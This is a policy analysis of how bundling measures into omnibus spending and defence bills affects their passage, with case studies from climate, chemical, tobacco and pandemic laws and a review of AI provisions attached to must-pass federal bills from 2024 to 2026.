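"Unusually" here means one standard deviation above the average. Krutz's explanation is that leaders use packages to rescue bills that would fail alone, but leave out very prominent ones because members and presidents want to decide on those separately. In 1982, for example, Congress had let an airport development programme lapse, and its supporters disagreed about where it should go. A separate bill would have had to pass nine committees. Senate leaders attached the programme to a popular tax bill instead, and the chairman of the House aviation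 subcommittee was glad to avoid a fight over amendments.

Some of these estimates may be too large. Krutz judged opposition from accounts of bills in an annual almanac. The almanac's writers often knew that a bill had ended up in a package and may have mentioned its opponents to explain why. Krutz measured prominence by the length of the same accounts, but an attached bill's account may have been shorter because the almanac covered the bill under the package. Neither problem is likely to reverse the finding about opposition, since the airport case and others like it are well documented.

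Ten people who had worked on omnibus spending bills gave Reynolds and Hanson a different account in 2019. All were anonymous except Representative Tom Cole, a senior Republican on the House Appropriations Committee. They said that leaders almost never added a measure unless the committee responsible for its subject had cleared it. The chair and the most senior minority member of that committee in each chamber, known as the "Four Corners", had to agree. A former Senate aide said that additions were almost always "additive to the vote totals in both bodies". Leaders wanted measures that members already knew well, and avoided any that might lose votes for the package.

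Reynolds and Hanson also collected 235 non-spending provisions that Congress added to omnibus spending laws between 2007 and 2016, and traced them to 374 separate bills. About half had a cosponsor from the other party. On a scale from 0, where all of a bill's cosponsors belong to one party, to 1, where they divide evenly between the parties, the added provisions averaged 0.32 and public laws in general averaged 0.38. The additions were therefore slightly more partisan, which one wouldn't expect from the interviews alone. Additions also don't always win votes. LegBranch points out that no Republican voted for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health-care law, even though it contained many provisions that Republicans had first proposed.

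The two studies disagree partly because they cover different legislation. Krutz's packages are older and include tax, health and crime bills as well as spending bills. Reynolds and Hanson left out policy riders within the spending bills, which are the kind that draw veto threats from presidents.

Who opposes a bill explains most of the remaining discrepancy. The House and Senate committees on public lands began looking for must-pass bills to attach their land bills to because a handful of senators were filibustering even tiny ones. Krutz would have recorded these bills as facing opposition in Congress, but the committee leaders of both parties supported them, and they gained votes for the package. Similarly, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee helped attach the airport programme. A package is good at getting a measure past a few determined opponents or a crowded calendar, but it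 is much less useful when one of the opponents is a committee chair whose consent the leaders want.

The Four Corners sometimes accept measures they dislike. A House committee aide told Reynolds and Hanson that talks begin with each corner naming a "must have", often something partisan that the other three oppose. The negotiators then add smaller items, many of them bipartisan, and try to soften whatever they find most objectionable in the other side's requests.

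### What this means for a contested frontier provision

On Krutz's evidence, opposition from some members or from the president is no reason to give up on a package. Several committees also have jurisdiction over AI, which in Krutz's data makes a bill more likely to be included in a package. Being well known is a bigger handicap than such opposition. A well-known frontier AI bill that divides Congress resembles the case in the last row of the table, while a short, little-known clause has better prospects.

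A clause that few people notice is also easy to weaken. In 1998 Senator Robert Byrd said of a large spending bill, "Only God knows what's in this monstrosity." In an Oxford master's thesis, *Frankenstein's bills*, Kellogg (2026) measured how far individual sections of American, French and EU laws strayed from the subject in the title. Sections strayed further where interest groups spent more on lobbying, except on issues that already had a lot of public attention. Kellogg suggests that groups also use this lack of attention to weaken popular policies. Few voters will read every draft of an AI bill, but AI companies can pay people to do so. The finding is a correlation, but it gives some support to Leicht's fear that well-funded opponents would remove frontier clauses from a popular bill.

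The interviews suggest two ways a catastrophic-risk provision could get into a bundled bill. A modest provision, such as money for testing models or a duty to report to an agency, could join the smaller items if no committee leader objects. Mandatory audits would probably need to be a must-have for one of the four corners, and each corner has only one or a few of those. In the worked example, blocs B and C dropped A's audits because they didn't need A's votes. If A had an ally in one of the four corners, that ally could refuse to clear the deal, and B and C would have to bargain. Where several committees share a subject, however, each may want to clear the text, so the shared responsibility that encourages leaders to bundle also lets more people block the bill.

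Leaders also consider whose problem a measure would solve. The interviewees mentioned floods, loyal members who had taken difficult votes, and senators facing re-election. One successful addition, in 2017, saved the health insurance of retired coal miners. Some of the miners had received letters saying that their cover would end and had wept in a congressman's office. Sponsors of frontier AI rules can seldom point to people like these miners, so they may depend more on a senator who cares enough to threaten a filibuster, which the interviewees said sometimes works.

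One Senate aide said that a sponsor who turns up the day before is too late, and that successful sponsors have spent months collecting promises. Of the provisions that Reynolds and Hanson studied, 94% had already appeared in at least one separate bill, and the average provision had 2.4 related bills. Introducing a narrow frontier bill may therefore be a good way to prepare for a package, even if the bill has no chance of passing by itself. The same selection problem applies, though, because sponsors introduce most of their ideas as bills anyway, including the ones that fail.

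### Evidence from the states, and a better test

State legislatures bundle for similar reasons. During a long filibuster in Nebraska in 2023, legislators began combining bills because they had too little time to debate each one separately. One law combined restrictions on abortion with restrictions on transgender care, according to CSG Midwest's *Capital Closeup* (2024). A state court upheld it because both parts concerned health care. Nobody can say which of the two measures would have passed alone.

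*Strategic compromise*, a study of education laws in California, Illinois and Texas, comes closer to an answer. Legislatures passed fewer reforms to the quality of education where opposition was stronger, but bundling those reforms with measures on access to education counteracted this effect. Supporters of an AI package hope for the same result. However, legislators chose which reforms to bundle, and they may have chosen the ones they already expected to pass. Unlike frontier AI rules, school reforms also have local constituents who notice the benefits.

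A convincing test would compare provisions with equal support, some of which went into packages and some of which were left out for reasons unrelated to their prospects. The best source would be a list of everything members asked leaders to add to a particular bill, so that researchers could compare the provisions that barely made it in with those that barely missed. Reynolds and Hanson say no such list exists. Researchers could also find provisions that all four corners had cleared for a package that then collapsed over something else, and count how many later became law without it. They would need to follow these provisions for several years, since a provision that misses one package may pass in a later one.

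A third comparison could use changes in how state courts enforce single-subject rules. Briffault (2019), in *The Single-Subject Rule*, finds that 43 state constitutions limit each bill to one subject. If a state's courts suddenly began to enforce this limit strictly, legislators there would lose the option of bundling for reasons unrelated to any particular bill. If bundling helps bills pass, the passage rate for contested measures should then fall relative to the rate for similar measures in states where the courts had not changed course. Comparing states with and without the rule would not be enough, because courts as lenient as Nebraska's leave legislators nearly as free to bundle as if there were no rule. Researchers would also have to check which duties survived in the laws that passed, since a sponsor of catastrophic-risk rules gains little from a package that passes without the audits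 in the original bill.

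## Risk measures passed inside climate and public-health packages

The histories of individual laws can show what a measure lost before it passed, which passage rates can't. Since 2009 Congress has tried to put rules on greenhouse gases, pandemics and global catastrophe into larger bills, with very different results. The cases are few and well known, so they are better evidence of how such bargains work than of how often they succeed.

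### From a climate package to a single group of gases

The American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009, known as Waxman–Markey after its sponsors, would have capped total greenhouse gas emissions and let companies buy and sell permits to emit. The bill also promised clean-energy jobs and energy independence. Nine House committees shared responsibility for it. To win votes, its sponsors offered many of the permits free to electricity companies and other industries. With these concessions, the bill passed the House by 219 votes to 212, so four members changing sides would have defeated it. In the Senate, Republicans threatened a filibuster, supporters had no prospect of getting the 60 votes needed to overcome it, and leaders never brought the bill to the floor.

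In 2020, Congress passed a much narrower climate measure, the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act. It phases down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), powerful greenhouse gases used in air conditioners and refrigerators, and requires their production and consumption to fall by 85% by 2036. Rhodium Group's *Climate Progress in the Year-End Stimulus* judged that this might be Congress's most effective step on emissions in over a decade. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the emissions avoided through 2050 would nearly equal three years of emissions from American power stations, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Phasing Down HFCs*.

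Scientific American's *Congress Passes Major Climate Legislation in Year-End Omnibus* reports that environmental groups brought Democrats to the bill and industry brought Republicans. In March 2020 its lead sponsors, Democrat Tom Carper and Republican John Kennedy, tried to attach it to a bipartisan energy bill, but the dispute over HFCs derailed negotiations on the energy bill too. Senator John Barrasso, who chaired the committee in charge, wanted federal law to preempt state rules on HFCs, while many Democrats wanted states to keep their role. Nine states had adopted HFC laws since 2018 and six more had proposals pending, according to Brookings' *When climate policy works*. Preemption would therefore have spared companies a patchwork of state rules by overriding laws that states had already passed.

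The three senators reached a deal in September. AHRI (2020), which represents makers of heating and cooling equipment, described most of the changes as minor and said they addressed the concerns of smaller HFC users. On preemption, Barrasso got a clause that blocks new state rules for at least five years, but only for certain uses where substitutes are hard to find. It doesn't cover heating and air conditioning, which disappointed the contractors' association ACCA (ACHR News, *Congress Approves HFC Phasedown Plan in Omnibus Bill*). Congress then added the AIM Act to its December 2020 spending package.

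This fits what congressional staff told Reynolds and Hanson about the power of committee leaders. Carper and Kennedy had supporters in both parties but still had to satisfy the chair, which they did by giving him a small part of what he had asked for.

NRDC's *Bipartisan HFC Bill Gets Socially-Distanced Senate Hearing* argued that preemption was unnecessary. During the phase-out of an earlier group of coolants, states acted while there was no effective federal programme and stepped back once there was one. If states did the same with AI, a strong federal frontier rule would give developers much of the uniformity they want without preemption. But states also regulate chatbots, deepfakes and automated decisions, and a frontier rule would give them no reason to step back from those.

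### Chemical safety in exchange for state powers

Four years earlier, Congress had made a larger exchange over toxic chemicals. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 let the EPA restrict them, but tens of thousands went unregulated for decades, and some states passed their own laws. The American Chemistry Council's *2016 Amendments to TSCA* describes the result as a confusing patchwork for consumers and businesses. The industry wanted any reform to strongly preempt state laws, and disagreement over preemption had doomed earlier bills, according to K&L Gates' *The Most Contentious Issue* (2016).

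The 2016 reform, the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, gave both sides something substantial. The EPA must now ban, phase out or restrict any high-priority chemical that presents an unreasonable risk, and courts can enforce its deadlines. Industry fees help pay for the work. In return, the act limits state action on chemicals the EPA is handling, though it protects some existing state rules. ECOS (2016), the association of state environmental agencies, reported that many states felt strongly about keeping their power to act independently.

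Senator Barbara Boxer, a liberal Democrat who had negotiated with the conservative Republican James Inhofe, told the Senate that the bill was better than current law (Congressional Record, 2016). The House passed it by 403 votes to 12 and the Senate by a voice vote (Squire Patton Boggs, 2016), though few laws that bind a large industry pass so easily.

The bargain was still in force ten years later. *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety*, updated in March 2026 by the campaign group Toxic-Free Future, credits the act with giving the EPA important new powers. The group criticizes loopholes, slow progress and undue limits on the states, but says states can still take the lead on many chemicals, perhaps most.

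In an AI bargain, the scope of the exchange may matter as much as its size. The chemical law traded state powers over chemicals for federal duties on chemicals. A bill that displaced state laws on many uses of AI but imposed new duties only on frontier developers would give nothing in return to people who rely on the state laws about other uses. They would have good reason to oppose it even if the frontier rule were excellent.

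### What leaders left out of spending packages

In December 2019 Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco and e-cigarettes from 18 to 21. Senator Mitch McConnell, then the majority leader, had introduced the measure with Democrat Tim Kaine. Its supporters had been looking for a way to pass it, according to CNN's *Measure to raise legal age for tobacco sales to 21*, and they attached it to a set of must-pass spending bills. The package passed the House 297 to 120 and the Senate 71 to 23.

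Altria, the largest American tobacco company, and the e-cigarette maker Juul both supported raising the tobacco age. Tobacco companies thought a higher age would disrupt their business less than other measures under discussion, according to Tobacco Reporter's *U.S. Senate OKs Higher Tobacco Age* (2019). They feared a ban on flavoured e-cigarettes. In a speech in the Congressional Record, one senator who supported the higher age insisted that limits on flavours should accompany it, because Altria and Juul believed that the age limit alone would put them "in the clear". The package raised the age but left out the flavour ban, according to NAQC's *Congress Clears Key FY20 Funding Hurdle* (2019).

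Health campaigners still praised the new age limit. But several feared that the White House would use it to avoid the flavour ban it had promised, according to KFF Health News' *Health Highlights In Congress' $1.4 Trillion Spending Bill*. Leicht warned that AI companies have a similar incentive to offer quick fixes. A duty to publish safety frameworks could be such a fix if it made Congress lose interest in audits.

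The spending package of December 2022 included much of the PREVENT Pandemics Act. Sekar (2023), in *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)*, calls the act the first set of broad reforms to pandemic preparedness since COVID-19 began. The act created a pandemic office to serve as "mission control", strengthened health data collection and required Senate confirmation for the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The medical colleges' association AAMC reports that the whole package passed the Senate by 68 votes to 29 and the House by 225 to 201.

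Congressional leaders dropped a proposal for a commission to study COVID, modelled on the one that investigated the September 11 attacks, according to Axios (2022). The inquiry could have embarrassed officials from two administrations, which may be why it lacked support. The $1.7 trillion package also contained no major new money for COVID or future pandemics, which some experts said would leave Americans vulnerable, according to Axios' *Congress' pandemic prep effort receives mixed reviews* (2022). Even with the pandemic still going on, Congress had agreed to reorganise the government's response but not to investigate it or spend much more on it. Supporters of frontier AI rules can hardly expect more, since the catastrophe they want to prevent hasn't happened.

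Axios' *The health care policies that didn't make the cut* (2022) reports that leaders also left out the VALID Act, whose requirements academic medical centres had called burdensome. The act would have replaced a patchwork of rules for medical tests. A popular bill to speed up approvals for patients in private Medicare plans had passed the House, but it failed because its estimated cost was higher than expected and the Congressional Budget Office didn't revise the estimate in time.

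The closest precedent for a frontier provision was the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, a version of which was included in the annual defence bill for 2023. The Act defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could seriously harm, set back or destroy human civilisation worldwide. As introduced in June 2022, it required the President to set up a committee of federal agencies and send Congress a detailed assessment of such risks, according to ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). The version in the defence bill assigned the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal disaster agency instead.

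LegiScan's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) lists two Republican and two Democratic sponsors and records that the separate bill died in the Senate. However, its lead sponsor, Rob Portman, the senior Republican on the Senate's homeland security committee, got 16 of his priorities into the defence bill, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sen. Rob Portman Details Homeland Security Provisions in FY23 NDAA*. Through that bill, a clause about the end of civilisation became law alongside technical corrections for a cybersecurity agency, apparently without much argument.

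The riders that passed met weak resistance from the people who had to comply. The pandemic office and the catastrophic-risk committee made work only for the government. The HFC and tobacco measures bound companies, but leading companies supported them. The VALID Act would have bound institutions that objected, and congressional leaders dropped it. These cases support what the staff interviews suggested, that modest provisions get into such bills more easily than mandatory audits would, though half a dozen cases are too few to establish a rule.

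### Climate subsidies and the 51-vote route

Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 through budget reconciliation, a procedure that protects certain tax and spending bills from a filibuster, the obstacle that had stopped Waxman–Markey. They needed only a simple majority in the Senate, and no Republican voted for the act. It subsidised clean energy instead of limiting emissions, and combined the subsidies with measures on drug prices and corporate taxes. Democrats also accepted new oil and gas leasing to secure the last votes in their own party.

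The climate part of the Inflation Reduction Act created or expanded 20 tax credits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025). Supporters of such programmes often expect them to survive because members of Congress will hesitate to vote against a credit that supports factory jobs in their districts. *What Survived?* (2025), by the BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of unions and environmental groups, points to billions of dollars of private investment and new factories that the credits had already encouraged.

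In July 2025 Republicans used the same procedure to undo much of the act. Krawczyk reports in *Trump signs ‘Big, Beautiful Bill,’ spelling disaster for clean energy* that the House approved the final text by 218 votes to 214. The Congressional Research Service lists three electric-vehicle credits that the law repealed. The law also cut back credits for wind and solar power and took back unspent money from several of the act's programmes. Nuclear and geothermal energy kept many of their incentives, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress’s “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments* (2025).

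The subsidies' beneficiaries may have limited the cuts, since the Senate softened them slightly before passing them and some industries did much better than others. But three years of investment didn't protect the electric-vehicle credits from a party that wanted money for tax cuts, and the size of the subsidies may even have made them a target. Frontier AI rules cost the government little, so nobody would need to repeal them to balance a budget.

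### What voters make of packages

Leaders bargain with one another, but they also think about voters. The best-known evidence that voters like packages comes from Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020), who ran two conjoint experiments on a representative sample of 2,476 Americans. In a conjoint experiment, researchers assemble proposals at random from a list of components to estimate how much each component raises or lowers support. These experiments tested 40 climate, social and economic policies, according to the abstract published by Auburn University.

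Adding economic policies, such as a jobs guarantee or retraining for fossil-fuel workers, to a climate package raised support for it by an average of 12 percentage points, according to the researchers' own account in Common Dreams (2020). Adding social policies, such as affordable housing and a $15 minimum wage, raised support by an average of 11 points. The economic policies did not reduce support among Republicans. Government-run health insurance and free college increased support overall but reduced it among Republicans.

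The same researchers then surveyed 1,049 people in May 2020 about economic rescue packages. This time climate policy was added to the package, as a frontier rule would be added to a child-safety bill. Including investment in wind and solar power raised support for a rescue package by 8.5 points and again did not reduce support among Republicans.

A later experiment found no such gains. In *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024) asked 2,521 American adults about four climate policies, including a carbon tax and a clean-electricity requirement. One group saw the climate policies alone, and four other groups each saw them paired with one kind of extra policy. The researchers converted responses to a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support). The middle column below gives the change in support for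 the whole sample, and the last two give average support among those at its liberal and conservative ends.

| Policy added to the climate measure | Change in overall support | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Economic redistribution | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Infrastructure | −0.01 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Social justice | −0.05 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| A pause in new EPA regulations | −0.08 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

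Only the last two overall changes were statistically significant. The pause in regulations was meant to attract conservatives, but it barely changed their support and lowered support among liberals. Social justice measures barely changed liberals' support and lowered support among conservatives. Leaf Van Boven, one of the researchers, explained in UC Santa Barbara's *Climate change policies lose popularity when combined with pausing regulations* that people oppose policies they dislike more strongly than they support policies they like.

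The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Only one of the four redistribution policies in the later experiment dealt with union jobs in clean energy. The others were a tax rise for high earners, monthly cash payments and a public health insurance option, and a similar health policy had already reduced Republican support in the earlier experiment. Support seems to depend more on which policies are combined than on whether they are combined at all.

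People also look for drawbacks in policy packages. In *The effects of policy design complexity on public support for climate policy*, Fesenfeld (2022) asked 9,115 people in the United States and Germany about measures to reduce meat-eating and the use of fossil-fuel cars. Respondents thought packages would work better than single measures but would also restrict their lives more, and complexity could draw their attention to the burdensome parts. Even so, adding measures that people wanted could increase support for ones they didn't. In *Examining public support for comprehensive policy packages to tackle unhealthy food environments*, packages received 65.4% support on average, but respondents chose a single measure over the package in almost half of all choices.

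None of these experiments tested AI rules. Child safety is popular in both parties, so it would presumably help a frontier rule as jobs helped climate policy, though an age check for every adult user might become the burden that people notice. Preemption seems more like the pause in EPA regulations, because it would put off many people who want AI rules and might attract few who don't. Yet preemption helped pass both the HFC and chemical laws because industry and a committee chair wanted it, which a survey of voters would not have shown.

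Adding benefits for voters to a frontier AI rule may also win less support than adding them to a climate policy. Voters' support for climate policies falls when they consider the costs (Gazmararian, Mildenberger and Tingley 2023), and jobs or cash can make up for a higher fuel bill. Auditing a few AI developers has no noticeable cost for most voters, so there is little to compensate them for. The legislators who need persuading are probably worried about developers rather than voters' bills.

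### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Inflation Reduction Act is a poor model for passing frontier AI rules because it passed through reconciliation, which would mostly be unavailable for them. Senators can object to any provision in a reconciliation bill whose effect on the budget is incidental, and keeping it then takes 60 votes. A duty to publish a safety framework or submit to an audit would almost certainly be open to that objection, unlike a tax credit. The 68 votes for the 2022 spending package and the 71 for the tobacco package are therefore better guides to the support a frontier provision would need than the bare majority that passed the climate subsidies.

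The same obstacle protects a rule once it is law. A later majority of 51 senators could cancel the climate credits, but repealing the HFC schedule or the tobacco age directly would normally take 60 votes. An audit requirement has fewer likely defenders than a tax credit, perhaps only the auditing firms and the safety groups that fought for it. It may still remain in the statute longer because opponents would need more votes to repeal it.

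A catastrophic-risk rule for AI can remain law and still have little effect, because compliance is hard to judge. Anyone can check whether a shop sells cigarettes to a 19-year-old, and the AIM Act sets a percentage by which HFCs must fall. Judging whether an audit of a frontier model is thorough depends on standards that an agency writes later and on officials who can tell a good audit from a bad one. Opponents who lack the votes for repeal can ask for weak standards, or cut the agency's money in a spending or reconciliation bill. Congress took back unspent climate funds that way in 2025.

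A frontier bill could copy two partial remedies from the chemical law. Fees from the regulated companies make an agency less dependent on each year's spending bill, and court-enforceable deadlines let outsiders sue when the agency does nothing. Both help the few people who care about the rule when everyone else has stopped paying attention, but neither creates a large group of beneficiaries.

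## AI provisions attached to must-pass federal bills

Since 2024, members of Congress have tried to attach AI measures to several spending and defence bills. Most of the measures that became law this way concern the government's own use of AI, and few require anything of AI companies. Party leaders removed some popular measures from the bills in the last days of negotiation.

### How a provision gets onto a bill

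A sponsor can ask the House or Senate Armed Services Committee to include the provision in its version of the defence bill, or can file an amendment once the committee has finished. If the provision falls under another committee's jurisdiction, that committee's leaders normally have to clear it. Reynolds and Hanson's interviewees described the same practice for spending bills.

In the House, the Rules Committee chooses which amendments get a vote. Individual senators can delay almost anything, so the senior members of the Senate committee collect the changes that both parties accept into a manager's amendment, which the Senate can adopt in one step. The September 2024 package contained 93 amendments. According to Axios' *The tech provisions in the Senate NDAA amendment package* (2024), the Senate didn't plan to debate it on the floor. The package's managers meant to use it in talks with the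 House, so inclusion didn't guarantee that a provision would be in the final text. Negotiators from both chambers then settle that text, and each chamber votes on it as a whole.

Funding bills often follow a shorter path because party leaders put them together close to a deadline and can add or drop whole bills within a day.

A provision can fail at several points. A committee leader can refuse to clear it, or one senator can keep it out of the manager's amendment. Negotiators can drop it because only one chamber wanted it. Party leaders can cut it at the end to rescue the larger bill. Members seldom cast recorded votes on these decisions, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for them.

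### The TAKE IT DOWN Act, attached and alone

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. Its lead sponsors were Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The Senate passed it without objection in early December 2024, and on 17 December House leaders put it in a bill to keep the government open until March, as Axios (2024) reported.

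Elon Musk and President-elect Trump attacked the funding bill the next day, according to Tech Policy Press. They complained about its size and the debt limit, not about its deepfake provision, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. On 19 December, Speaker Mike Johnson released a shorter bill that dropped the act, along with limits on American investment in Chinese technology and several other tech measures, according to Axios (2024). The House rejected that version by 235 votes to 174. The third version, which also left out the act, passed the House by 366 votes to 34 and the Senate by 85 to 11.

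Cruz had asked the House to pass the act separately under suspension of the rules, a procedure that allows no floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. The House didn't pass it before the Congress ended, so the bill died. Its sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025. The Senate passed it without objection on 13 February, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 on 28 April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May.

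Losing its place in the funding bill therefore delayed the act by about five months. If the first funding bill had passed, researchers would have counted the act as a success for bundling, although the 409 to 2 vote suggests that it could have passed on its own. This selection problem makes Krutz's success rates hard to interpret.

A separate bill can also stall, even with similar support. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible. The Senate passed it without objection in 2024, and that December Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said House Republican leaders were committed to moving it, but they didn't. The Senate passed it again in January 2026, and by mid-November the House still hadn't taken it up, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). One difference is that Melania Trump had campaigned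 for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which gave House leaders a reason to find time for it.

### The AI package of December 2024

In the same weeks, Speaker Johnson and the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, were discussing a wider set of AI bills to attach to a must-pass bill. Encode had lobbied for a comprehensive package covering safety, innovation and American leadership. The bill closest to frontier policy was the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the U.S. AI Safety Institute a basis in law. President Biden had created the institute, which worked on standards for testing AI models, through an executive order that Trump had promised to repeal.

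The bill looked like an easy addition. It had sponsors from both parties and imposed no duties on developers. Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a letter supporting it, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the House version, told NOTUS he was "highly confident" that at least part of it would advance.

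Cruz was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee and was about to become its chairman. When the committee approved the bill that summer, he said it would write a "radical" institute into law, the government technology site MeriTalk reported. He also proposed replacing the bill's text with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI order and anything similar, but no other senator supported the proposal. Yet in December he and a few other Republicans kept this bill and several others out of the must-pass legislation, according to Axios (2024). Schumer said Senate Republicans had walked away from the talks after winning the election. Republicans would control both chambers within weeks, so they had little reason to compromise.

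The riders on pandemics and global catastrophe suggested that Congress readily accepts measures that create work only for the government. The failure of the institute's bill shows that such measures can still be blocked if a committee leader objects. Senator Cruz, who wrote the successful TAKE IT DOWN Act, was the main obstacle to the institute's bill. Frontier advocates had persuaded the companies and most of the committee, but they also needed his support.

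The other bills did no better:

- The VET AI Act, on auditing AI systems, had cleared the Commerce Committee but went no further.
- The CREATE AI Act would have set up a national research resource for AI, and the TEST AI Act concerned facilities for testing AI systems. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2024) shows that the committee formally reported both to the Senate on 17 December, the day the funding bill came out.
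- The Kids Online Safety Act had passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July, but its supporters couldn't get it into the funding bill either.

Congress did pass some AI provisions that month, in the defence bill for fiscal 2025. They set up an AI security centre in the National Security Agency and a pilot programme for AI software in military shipyards, depots and factories (Axios, 2024). The law firm Mintz (2024) called these the first AI provisions this Congress would pass, and probably the last, and noted that they promoted the military's use of AI without substantially regulating it.

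The institute might not have gained much from a rider, because it was running on a $10 million grant and the bill provided no new money. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat on the House AI task force, told NOTUS that without more money the legislation was "just noise". But a permanent legal basis would have made the institute harder to abolish. In March 2026 Senator Blackburn was still proposing to write its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, into law.

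### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Negotiators released the compromise text of the fiscal 2026 defence bill, more than 3,000 pages long, on a Sunday night in December 2025. It left out the proposed preemption of state AI laws, according to MeriTalk. It also left out the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American customers before exporting them to China. The Senate had included that measure in the version it passed two months earlier. Trump signed the bill on 18 December, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

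MeriTalk reported that the House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the 2027 defense authorization bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June 2026, after a 14-hour session, and that the Senate committee later approved its own by 18 votes to 9. On 14 July, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate because they opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost. As of mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In mid-November, Congress expected to finish the bill in the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress in January.

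**Chip exports.** The Senate manager's amendment contains three bills on AI chips, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report reprinted by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks. The AI OVERWATCH Act would write into law for 18 months the current ban on selling the most advanced chips to countries such as China. According to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the campaign for the three bills.

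The tech industry opposes all three, and the export ban has already shrunk from two years to 18 months. The House left the three bills out of its defence bill, although its Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of them separately. They are in much the same position as the GAIN AI Act was a year before. In a November column, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to leave such chip controls out.

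A measure dropped in negotiations can still influence policy. Banks' office says the administration used the main principles of the GAIN AI Act in a January 2026 export rule, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). His new bill would write that rule's controls into law. Congress also takes up the defence bill every year, so a sponsor who loses in December can try again the next summer.

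The manager's amendment also includes a bill on online child exploitation from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. It would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse, and would penalise certain platforms for failing to report child pornography. The bill has little to do with defence, but Hawley and Durbin lead the Judiciary subcommittee that handles crime, so they are well placed to clear it. Durbin retires in January and is pressing colleagues to finish the defence bill before then, Mollenkamp reports.

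**An antitrust exemption.** Banks and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, filed the amendment closest to a frontier AI provision. Its text, in the Congressional Record for 13 July 2026, covers much the same dangers as California's SB 53: help with weapons of mass destruction, disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI that people can no longer control or switch off. It also covers AI that improves itself in a way that makes these outcomes reasonably likely.

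Antitrust law can make it risky for rival companies to agree to hold back their products, even for safety's sake. The amendment would let AI companies share information and assistance on these dangers. It would also let them agree to delay or limit a model's training or release if they first told the Attorney General which risk concerned them and what they planned to restrict. They wouldn't need permission, but the Attorney General could ask a court to stop them for acting in bad faith or unreasonably limiting competition. In a lawsuit, the companies would have to prove their good faith. The government would have to keep their notices secret, so the public might never learn of such a pause.

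*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. AI companies have also asked for a broader one that would allow a coordinated slowdown. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called their request "moat-digging", which means using regulation to keep competitors out. The accusation could also hurt the narrow exemption, since opponents can present that exemption as a first step towards the broader one.

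The amendment proposed for the 2027 bill is a frontier provision in the sense that it targets catastrophic risk, but it would only permit companies to act. None of the main AI provisions in either chamber's bill would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits or report incidents to a civilian agency.

Other proposals apply the language of frontier safety to the military. The House Armed Services Committee's draft included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, but only within the Defense Department. In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, Foushee asked for a review of catastrophic risks from the department's own use of advanced AI. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate committee approved rules on autonomous weapons that emphasise human judgment while urging the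 Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

### Which provisions last, and at what cost

| Measure | Bill it was meant to join | Who would have to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Funding bill, December 2024 | Platforms | Dropped, then passed alone |
| AI Safety Institute | Defence or funding bill, December 2024 | Government | Never attached |
| AI security centre | Defence bill, fiscal 2025 | Government | Law |
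| GAIN AI Act | Defence bill, fiscal 2026 | Chipmakers | Dropped in negotiations |
| Steering committee on advanced AI | Defence bill, fiscal 2026 | Government | Law |
| Three chip bills | Defence bill, fiscal 2027 | Chip and equipment makers, government | In the Senate manager's amendment |
| Hawley–Durbin bill | Defence bill, fiscal 2027 | Platforms | In the Senate manager's amendment |

The two provisions in the table that became law as riders were the AI security centre and the steering committee. Both dealt with the government's own work and fell within the defence committees' jurisdiction.

 

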